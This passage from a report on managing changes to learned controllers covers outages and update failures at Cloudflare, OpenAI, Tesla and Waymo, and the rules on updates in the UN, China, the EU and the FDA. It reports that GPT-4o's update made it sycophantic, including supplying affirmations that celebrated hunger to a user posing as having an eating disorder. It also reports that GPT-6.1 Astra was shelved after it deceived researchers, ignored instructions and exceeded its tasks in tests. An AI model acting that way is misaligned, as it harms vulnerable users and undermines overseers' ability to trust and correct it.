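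The Yokogawa manager who proposed the Yokkaichi butadiene controller project had served on a committee that drew up these guidelines, as had the general manager of production engineering at the company that ran the plant. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the controller among seven worked cases. In March 2021, the guidelines described it as a reference system, with people deciding whether to use its recommendations. Direct control began ten months later. That switch called for a new assessment, because the required safety level depends partly on whether a person can step in. Tanoguchi says that Yokogawa verified the model by referring to the guidelines, but doesn't say whether it did so again for direct control or for the version that started in April 2022.

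## Two pushed updates in 2025: Cloudflare's bot detector and OpenAI's GPT-4o

At Yokkaichi, engineers install each new version of the controller at a single plant, but a pushed update typically goes to many customers at once. In 2025, two pushed updates to learned models went wrong on a very large scale, one at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites, and the other at OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT. Both companies published detailed accounts of what happened.

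### A file that grew too large

About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). When someone visits one of these sites, the request first reaches Cloudflare's servers, where a program called the core proxy runs security checks and passes it on. In one check, a machine-learning model scores each request for signs that it came from an automated program, or bot. Website owners can use the score to block bots.

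The model bases its score on "features", individual traits of a request. Software rebuilt the file that lists these features every five minutes and sent it to every server, because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly. In a postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) describes how the file brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025 (all times are UTC).

At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. They wanted queries to run under individual users' accounts, so that one user's bad query could not affect everyone else. The change also let users see details of a second set of tables, which duplicated the ones they could already see. The program that built the feature file looked up a table's columns using only the table's name, without specifying which set of tables to use, so it now received duplicates and wrote them into the file.

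The detector normally used about 60 features and had memory reserved for 200. When the file exceeded 200, the newer version of the core proxy crashed and visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, but the number of features more than tripled. Servers with the older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked large numbers of people. In a plant, the second failure would be more worrying, because operators notice a controller that stops much sooner than one that keeps running with wrong outputs.

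The engineers were updating the database gradually, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database answered the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, which agrees with independent monitoring by ThousandEyes (2025). The team took 129 minutes, until 13:37, to become confident that the file was the trigger, and another 53 minutes, until 14:30, to put an earlier, good file on all the servers. Some services did not recover until 17:06.

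### The change nobody proposed

Engineers planned the permissions change and released it in stages. Cloudflare's postmortem doesn't describe how anyone reviewed it, but a careful reviewer might well have approved it, because it worked as intended. The outage was caused by the new feature file, which nobody had proposed.

A month later, Cloudflare published a recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), which explains the gap. Cloudflare already used staged release for new software. Each new version went first to the company's own employees and then, if nothing went wrong, to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If monitoring detected a problem, the system automatically restored the old version. Configuration, meaning the settings and data files that the software reads, skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds.

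The plan describes a configuration change as modifying the values that control how software behaves. That is also a fair description of retraining, so Cloudflare's experience is a further reason to treat a retrained controller like a revised program. The plan calls the November file "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier", which describes the file as a change to the model.

A new file every five minutes comes to 288 a day, too many to hold a hazard review for each, but one review of the pipeline might have been enough. A HAZOP team that paired the guideword "more" with the number of features would have asked what happens above 200. It could then have required the software to check each new file and keep the old one if the check failed. Someone reviewing only the permissions change would have found the problem harder to spot, because they would have needed to know that a bot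 detector relied on the number of rows one query returned. The list of models suggested earlier for plants should therefore include the databases that supply those models.

### A warning that lost to the metrics

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updated the model. During training, the model writes answers, software rates them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal,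 which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Unlike Cloudflare's file, this update went through a review. It generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none specifically named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good scores and released the update.

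The good scores were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had used in training the update. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

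Serious but rare harm can also go unnoticed in an average. Suppose, for illustration, that the update harmed users in one conversation in a thousand, and that every harmed user gave a thumbs-down. The approval rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a gain of 0.2 points in ordinary conversations would more than offset that. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, 500,000 conversations a week would be harmful. In reality the test would be even less sensitive, because people often like flattery.

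OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

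### How the two compare with management of change

| | Cloudflare, November 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What people treated as the change | New database permissions | The whole model update |
| Who could have refused the harmful update | Nobody, since software sent out each file automatically | The people who decided on the launch; testers could only advise |
| Time to recognise the problem | 129 minutes from the first errors to suspecting the file | About two days from full release |
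| Time to restore the old version | 53 minutes | About 24 hours |
| Reason for accepting the update | None, because nobody made a decision | Users in the A/B test liked it |

MOC would have helped OpenAI mainly by not requiring its testers to prove that the new version was harmful. At Flixborough, a reviewer would have needed only to see that nobody had shown the pipe was strong enough, not to predict when it would break. Similarly, once OpenAI's testers had said that the new version's behaviour felt wrong, someone should have had to find out why before the launch. Whoever investigated could still have reached the wrong answer, as two qualified people did at CONDEA Vista when they recommended adding water to the reactor.

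Users could not refuse the update either. In the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple change log before each update and perhaps a way to defer or decline it. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The US process safety rule would have required a plant to tell its operators before the change took effect.

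A bad pushed update can also lead the supplier's customers to make unreviewed changes of their own. During Cloudflare's outage, some companies changed their internet routing to get around it. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for them, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether they had since become permanent. Plants use MOC time limits to keep temporary changes from becoming permanent.

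Both companies published good explanations afterwards. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem. But a change record has to be written beforehand, when it can still prevent the change.

### Cloudflare's next two outages

After its network failed in November, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, but it had not finished that work when the network failed again on 5 December. The company was protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, and its servers needed to examine more data in each request (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers released that change in stages, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the extra data. They switched the tool off using the system that reaches every server within seconds.

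The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so switching it off seemed harmless. Engineers followed an established procedure, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. For about 25 minutes, requests failed for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Olsen's warning about screening forms applies here, because a team that takes care only with changes that look dangerous will exempt this kind of change.

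The third outage came from the repair programme itself. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their own blocks of internet addresses to the wider internet, and staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare considered this manual work risky, so it automated the task. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new software was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting removal. Because of a mistake in the query, it received all 4,306 blocks and began deleting them.

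An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, but that did not restore the roughly 1,100 blocks it had already withdrawn. About 800 were working again within another two hours. The program had also deleted the settings for the remaining 300, and restoring those took until 23:03, more than five hours after the first deletions. The web hosting company Laravel (2026) reported that its systems were running normally but that nobody could reach them for about three and a quarter hours.

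Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but not what would happen when the program acted alone. Such a gap is easy to leave when automating a job, because the person who used to do it would have noticed a request to delete everything. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. Cloudflare has since planned an automatic limit that halts changes that are too fast or too broad. It would work like the fixed limit on valve movements in the hotel's chilled-water system.

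Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had completed the programme. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback to the previous version. A server that cannot read a new file keeps the old one, and if it has no old one it lets traffic through without the check. Cloudflare's own security systems had lengthened the earlier outages by locking engineers out of the tools they needed, so the company built backup access for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. A plant with a cloud-connected controller needs similar backup access so that operators can switch the controller off when the supplier's network is down.

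It is too early to say whether the repairs have worked. In late October 2026, Cloudflare's list of posts about outages contained no new outage of its own since February. The tracking site outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) recorded a partial outage in 20 locations on 4 November, with the cause still under investigation. But Cloudflare had described the failure of November 2025 as the first in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. If such failures occur at random about once every six years, the chance of getting through any six months without one is

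e^(−0.5 ÷ 6) ≈ 92%

even with no improvement at all. A count of the bad changes that the new system had caught at an early stage would be better evidence, but the May announcement does not give one.

### OpenAI refuses a release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on testers' judgement, even when the metrics looked good. Before that, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

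In September 2026, OpenAI did refuse a release. It confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar reason, based on reporting by the New York Times.

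This fits the 2025 promise and shows that OpenAI's review can stop a model the company wanted to sell. It is weaker evidence that the review would now catch another GPT-4o. Deceiving researchers is a much more obvious fault than excessive flattery, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had to weigh good scores against a tester's unease. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a major new model, while a retraining pipeline tends to produce small, frequent updates that give reviewers less reason to look closely.

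### Staged release and rollback in a physical plant

Staged release reduces harm by limiting how many machines a bad version reaches before someone withdraws it:

harm ≈ share of machines with the new version × time until withdrawal

In November, Cloudflare's main outage lasted 182 minutes, and the bad files went to every server. If the files had gone first to 1% of servers, and software had withdrawn them after five minutes (both figures are invented), the harm, measured as servers affected multiplied by minutes, would have been about 3,600 times smaller.

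A staged rollout works only if the fault appears during the first stage and someone is measuring the right thing. A first stage would easily have caught Cloudflare's fault, because servers crashed within moments of loading the file. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was itself a small first stage, but it measured whether users were pleased, so it didn't reveal the fault and OpenAI went ahead. A short first stage can also miss a fault that appears only under occasional conditions. If a furnace runs at low oil flow one day a month, a one-day trial has only about a one in thirty chance of exposing a fault that occurs at low flow.

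A plant with one furnace cannot try a new controller on 1% of it first. A supplier could update one plant at a time, as a carmaker can update a few vehicles first, but the first plant would bear the full risk. Cloudflare tries new software on free customers before paying ones, but a supplier of furnace controllers would need the first plant's consent, and that plant would need its own hazard review. A single plant can still stage a release by limiting what the new version may do. The new version might only give advice at first, as at Yokkaichi, then make small valve movements and later larger ones.

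Rollback has a stricter limit in a plant, where it prevents damage only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to restore < safety margin ÷ rate of rise

If furnace tubes are 60 °C below their limit and heating up by 5 °C a minute, the plant has 12 minutes before they reach it. In December, Cloudflare's automatic alerts came within three minutes, but engineers did not reverse the change until 24 minutes after making it. Automatic rollback could be much faster if it responds to tube temperature and not just to the controller's average error. Even then, the furnace needs a separate fuel shut-off that works whichever version of the controller is running.

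Returning to the old version also does not undo the consequences of the new one. Cloudflare could restore its traffic, though in February it had to rebuild deleted settings by hand. OpenAI could not undo what users had done on the model's advice. Similarly, reversing a change to a furnace does not repair a burst tube or heal anyone injured in the fire.

The furnace is easier to protect in one respect, because it can usually be stopped. If its controller cannot read a new file, cutting off the fuel halts production but is normally safe. At Cloudflare, stopping the traffic is itself the harm, so its servers now let requests through when the bot detector fails. Cloudflare's first choice is to keep the last good version of the file, but that is riskier for a furnace if the equipment has changed since.

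## Software updates to vehicles

Vehicles are the largest fleet of physical machines that receive remote updates to their learned controllers. A bad update can injure people directly, unlike the file that brought down Cloudflare's network.

### Tesla's release 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent owners in an early-access programme a new version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta) version 10.3 (Claims Journal, 2021). The next morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking, which can cause rear-end collisions.

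According to Tesla's filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, 2021), the company cancelled the update within hours on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, switching the two safety functions back on as each car received it. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

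The new software could break communication between two chips in the car when the car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently and could output negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which set off the warnings and the braking.

The fault could have occurred without any change in the networks' parameters, and engineers who ran the old and new networks on the same recorded video might well have found no difference. It appeared only in a complete car waking from standby, so a comparison of two versions has to include the hardware and its start-up states.

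The early-access group was already a first stage, but a large one. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. If each report came from a different car, a trial on 100 cars over the same period would have had about a 28% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 96% for a trial on 1,000 cars.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In December 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they had driven past stopped school buses. A software recall may not require a trip to a workshop. The company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and describes the remedy, which it may already have installed.

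Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software could then classify a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and make the taxi drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo does not say whether it retrained a model or rewrote code. Either way, the feature went wrong although nobody had changed it, like the furnace controller after the plant fits a larger fuel valve.

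Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event that it later traced to the fault occurred on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the correction, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

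Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour over 51 days, and no collisions. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. A 100,000-mile road test would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation. The chance of seeing the fault was higher, because not every event led to a citation, but simulating a taxi waiting beside a school bus would have been a much better test.

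Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had issued a fix, but the district listed at least five later violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of the violations may have involved taxis that had not yet received the fix.

In a January 2026 case with a different cause, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Revalidating the software alone would not have caught this, because the taxi's behaviour also depended on a person.

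Recalls of driverless fleets have continued. In May 2026 Waymo reported that its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In July Zoox issued a software recall because smoke might confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026).

### UN Regulation 156, step by step

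Most countries outside North America require type approval instead of letting carmakers certify their own vehicles. An authority tests a sample vehicle and approves the type before the carmaker can sell it. A remote update weakens that approval because the car on the road may no longer match the one the authority tested. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval. In Europe the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to SecureWorld.

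The UN regulation (2021) defines software as "digital data and instruction" and counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A neural network's parameters are digital data, so the regulation appears to cover retraining even if nobody edits any code. It is less clear that OSHA's phrase "computer program revisions" covers retraining.

The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the set of procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, though the authority can withdraw it and can check compliance at any time. Britain's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the assessment in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as based on audits, unlike assessments under conventional vehicle rules. The approval therefore covers the process that produces the updates, much like approval of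 a retraining pipeline, except that an outside body grants it.

For each update, the maker then has to assess and record several things:

- which other systems depend on the updated one
- whether the update affects any approved system, or the values used to approve it
- whether it adds or alters functions that the vehicle had when it was approved
- whether the existing test results still cover the modified vehicle
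- whether it affects anything else needed for safe operation.

This is the closest the regulation comes to a hazard review. The question about other systems could have helped with a fault like Waymo's if someone had thought of the school-bus feature. The question about test results is demanding for a learned controller, since two versions with equal scores can behave differently. A maker that took this question literally would have to repeat the tests after every retraining. But the maker answers these questions itself, and a maker that wants to release an update has an incentive to conclude that the old results still apply.

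If the update does affect an approval, the maker needs an extension of that approval or a new one. The regulation also requires safeguards to prevent anyone from altering an update or installing a false one. A vehicle must have enough power to finish installing an update, and if installation fails or is interrupted, it must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state. This recovery requirement would not have helped Tesla's owners, because their update installed correctly but then did not work properly.

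The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user, before installation, the purpose of the update, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. The regulation does not require the user's consent to the update.

### The number and the missing record

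After several of its accidents, ICI could not find out who had modified the equipment or when. UN Regulation 156 addresses part of that problem with the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of another UN regulation. For example, Regulation 79 covers steering, so the R79SWIN identifies the approved steering software.

An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The maker keeps a register that links the number to every relevant software version, before and after each update, and includes checksums for detecting altered files. After a crash, an investigator could therefore determine which steering software the authority had approved for that car and whether the installed files matched it. Few retraining pipelines let an outsider check an AI model in a comparable way.

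The number identifies the software but does not describe how the car's behaviour changed. It may stay the same when the behaviour changes, because the maker has to update it only if the modification leads to an extended or new approval. If a carmaker retrains a lane-keeping network and decides that the approval still holds, the new version might steer later in heavy rain while the car shows the same number as before. The register should list the new file and its checksum, but it would not describe the change in steering.

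The maker must keep a separate record, closer to a change record, that documents each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether anyone sought approval for it, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. But an entry reading "improves lane keeping; tests passed" could meet all of these requirements, and that is little more than a version log.

It is also unsettled whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should be able to see the maker's register. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists this question from the rule-makers' discussions. In another case on the site, Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement after one authority certified a maker's update system and another approved the vehicle.

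The World Forum, the UN body responsible for these rules, has adopted amendments that extend the use of the numbers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, makers that update vehicles already on the road will need a number for each regulation they assess during an update, unless they plan no updates to that system. In February 2026 the carmakers' association OICA doubted the value of writing the numbers into every UN regulation and warned of circular references (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026). OICA's objection is reasonable if the result is only more cross-references, since the numbers would not add any description of behaviour.

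### Reporting a defect or filing the update

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval to update them. According to NHTSA, as quoted by InsideEVs, a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any remote update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. It does not have to file one when it releases an update that introduces a defect.

NHTSA's record of a software change comes after the change itself, sometimes by months. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025, a month after the faulty release had spread through the fleet. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the investigation. Waymo filed its recall report on 10 December, after every affected vehicle had the correction. An earlier Waymo recall, for collisions with gates and chains, has a 2025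 number but covered software that predated a November 2024 release (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*). Tesla first reported to NHTSA about version 10.3 six days after releasing it, by which time all but 17 cars had the corrected version.

China requires manufacturers to notify regulators before updating vehicles remotely. A February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator divides remote updates into four classes, which the law firm CMS describes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. An update that doesn't change the vehicle's main technical parameters needs only a filing. One that changes them also needs a change permit, and one involving autonomous driving needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market. An update that removes a defect comes under the recall rules, and the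 manufacturer must immediately stop making and selling the defective vehicles. The market regulator checks the filings partly to prevent manufacturers from using updates to hide defects.

The scale of recalls helps explain the concern. According to China Daily, problems with driver assistance led to the recall of 2.56 million vehicles in China in 2024, 23% of all vehicles recalled there that year. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reports that a further draft in August 2025 would also bar companies from sending out updates without filing them first.

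| | United States | UN Regulation 156 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | Maker decides | Maker assesses and records it | Maker files it first |
| Update that affects approved characteristics | No approval step | Extended or new approval | Change permit and filing |
| Vehicle user | Letter to owners after a recall | Information before and after | Information, and the user's confirmation beforehand |
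| Defect found later | Recall report | Left to each country's recall law | Recall, and a halt to production and sale |

A filing would have given NHTSA a date and a description to compare with the first reports about school buses. It would probably not have stopped the August release, since Waymo's own engineers had not foreseen the problem. China's classes also depend on the list of main parameters, which now includes entries for driver assistance and for how the car senses its surroundings. But a retrained network that uses the same sensors for the same functions might change none of these entries and so need only a filing.

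### When a fix is urgent

The industry objects that requiring approval in advance leaves a fault in vehicles while reviewers deliberate, so delaying a safety fix also leads to deaths. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that its driverless cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure would strengthen the case for keeping the cars on the road while an update awaits approval. However, an average over all driving is weak evidence about a single update, because passing school buses is too rare to change the average much.

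A review before release is worth its delay if

days of delay × harm per day < chance of stopping a bad fix × harm the bad fix would do

Waymo's 12 citations in 51 days come to about 0.24 a day, so a two-day review would have allowed roughly 0.5 more. If the review had a 5% chance of stopping a bad fix that would have led to 12 citations (both figures are invented), it would have prevented 0.6 on average, slightly more than it allowed. A ten-day review would have allowed 2.4 and prevented the same 0.6. The objection is therefore much stronger against slow reviews than against reviews in general.

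The usual solution is to give urgent fixes a faster approval route and review them fully afterwards. Waymo did something similar. It validated its correction in the six days between deciding to send it early and the first installation, and a separate safety board reviewed the whole problem in December. Even with 10.3, Tesla tested for a night. A fast route should shorten the wait for signatures without skipping tests, and the later reviewers must be able to withdraw the fix. Otherwise a company could label every update urgent. Speed alone would not have satisfied Austin's school district, which complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

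Regulators can also shorten the wait by approving a plan for certain changes in advance, as the United States does for some medical devices. China's rule that users must confirm every update can lengthen the wait, because a driver who ignores the request keeps the defective version.

An operator can often stop its vehicles from doing the dangerous thing until a fix is ready. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and did not start returning to freeways until 25 June, which gave it over five weeks to find and correct the causes. The restriction may have added risk if some passengers travelled with human drivers instead. A plant that doubts a furnace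 controller can similarly switch to a PID controller, provided somebody has kept it tuned.

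## Fixed models in drug plants, pre-approved changes in medical devices

European regulators have proposed that drug factories use only fixed models for critical decisions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get advance approval to retrain their models. Neither approach applies to chemical plants, but drug factories have a lot in common with them, and a faulty medical device, like a faulty furnace, can injure people directly.

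### The draft ban on self-updating models

Companies that make medicines for the EU have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for running and documenting production. In July the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on a new annex about AI. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had written it with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates.

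PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models in critical applications, where an output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using a model to reject filled vials based on photographs would probably count as critical. In these applications, companies should use only static models, whose parameters no longer change, that always give the same output for the same input. This excludes self-updating models and chatbots.

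A company may still retrain a model by training a new version separately, testing it and installing it, as engineers do with the controller at Yokkaichi. It is less clear whether the draft allows a pipeline like Liveline's, which replaces one frozen model with another every few weeks. A company could argue that it does, because each version is static while it runs. But the draft also calls for an approved test plan before any test begins, and for someone to review, before approving the results, which features of the data led the model to its decisions. A pipeline that runs at night with nobody involved would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

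### Clauses 10.1 to 10.4

The draft's rules for models in operation amount to a short MOC procedure. Under clause 10.1, the company puts the model, the system that contains it and the whole process under change control before the model goes into service. It then documents every later change to any of them and evaluates whether the model needs a retest. It has to fully justify any decision not to retest. *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, by the consultancy QbD Group, interprets this as making a retest the default.

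The clause also covers changes to the physical objects that a model examines. If a supplier switches to slightly different glass, the company has to consider whether this affects the vial model, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The same question applied to the furnace's larger fuel valve.

A retest under the draft is much more demanding than Liveline's promotion gate. The test data should include every relevant subgroup and common and rare variations, with enough cases in each subgroup for statistical confidence. The people who train the model should not have had access to the test data, and the company should record how many times it has used that data.

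Clause 10.2 calls for configuration control (tracking which version and settings are installed) and for measures that detect unauthorised changes. A checksum would be enough for a file on the company's own server, as in the carmakers' software registers. Detecting changes is harder when the model runs on a supplier's computers. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the supplier can change the parameters, the standing instructions or the safety filters on its own schedule. The manufacturer may not be able to see these changes, so it would first need a contract obliging the supplier to report them.

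Under clauses 10.3 and 10.4, which deal with gradual change, the company should regularly monitor the model's performance, for example in case the lighting deteriorates, and check whether the inputs are still within the intended range. Performance is the more direct measure, but calculating it requires the correct answer for each vial, so somebody would have to reinspect a sample. Software can check the inputs on every photograph.

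An input check that looks at each reading separately can miss a new combination of familiar values. The pressure and temperature at Flixborough on the afternoon of the explosion were probably such a combination.

### The industry's objections and EMA's second thoughts

ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the regulators to allow self-updating models in critical applications if a company had evaluated them rigorously and could justify the risk. It argued, among other things, that the ban would restrict innovation. This is true but not very informative, because any safety rule restricts innovation to some extent.

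ISPE's objection to the word "critical" is stronger. The draft classes every application as critical or non-critical depending on whether its impact is "direct", but it doesn't define "direct", so a cautious company might treat nearly everything as critical. ISPE preferred a graduated scale and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact.

ISPE also thought that clause 10.1 went into too much detail about how to control changes. This is hard to accept, since the clause only requires a company to document changes, evaluate them and justify skipping a retest. ISPE more constructively suggested that companies account for drift when setting acceptance criteria and have a full plan for the model before testing it. That is fairly close to the FDA's approach.

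The consultation closed in October 2025. The responses suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI, and EMA invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the workshop questions, starting with how the annex could accommodate self-updating models and how a company would validate them. EMA also asked how guardrails, meaning separate checks that prevent or contain a model's errors, can stay effective when the model changes through updates, retraining and drift. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

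EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations to introduce all six topics on the open first day. The longest session, at 75 minutes, covered validation and managing a model over its lifetime. EMA's drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that EMA may replace the ban with conditions, but presents this as a personal reading. No final text had appeared by 11 August 2026, so the ban was still the published draft position. The inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date.

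### A plan in three parts

A company needs the FDA's authorisation to sell most medical devices that contain AI. It generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another application.

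The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The guidance is not binding, and makers do not have to have a plan.

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from other scanners, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, even continuous ones, and suggests that makers set limits on how far such updates can go. So the FDA could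 authorise the kind of self-updating model that the European draft would ban from critical work in a drug factory.

For each change, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against stated acceptance criteria, and install the update, including what the maker will tell users. The tests should compare a new version with both the latest version and the original device, which serves as the reference version to guard against creeping change. Similarly, when a company seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

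The impact assessment is the closest equivalent to a hazard review. For each modification, the maker compares the changed device with the unmodified one, discusses the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests will control those risks. It also considers how the modifications interact and their combined effect. The maker does this within its own quality system, and the guidance does not require a particular method such as HAZOP.

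A plan cannot include a change to the device's intended use, which by law must stay the same. The FDA also believes that it could seldom judge in advance a change to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. In one of its hypothetical examples, the plan for software that analyses photographs of skin lesions allows the maker to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker could add two such phones without a new application, but would have to submit one to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan did not mention, or to offer a version to patients instead of doctors.

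### An alarm in intensive care

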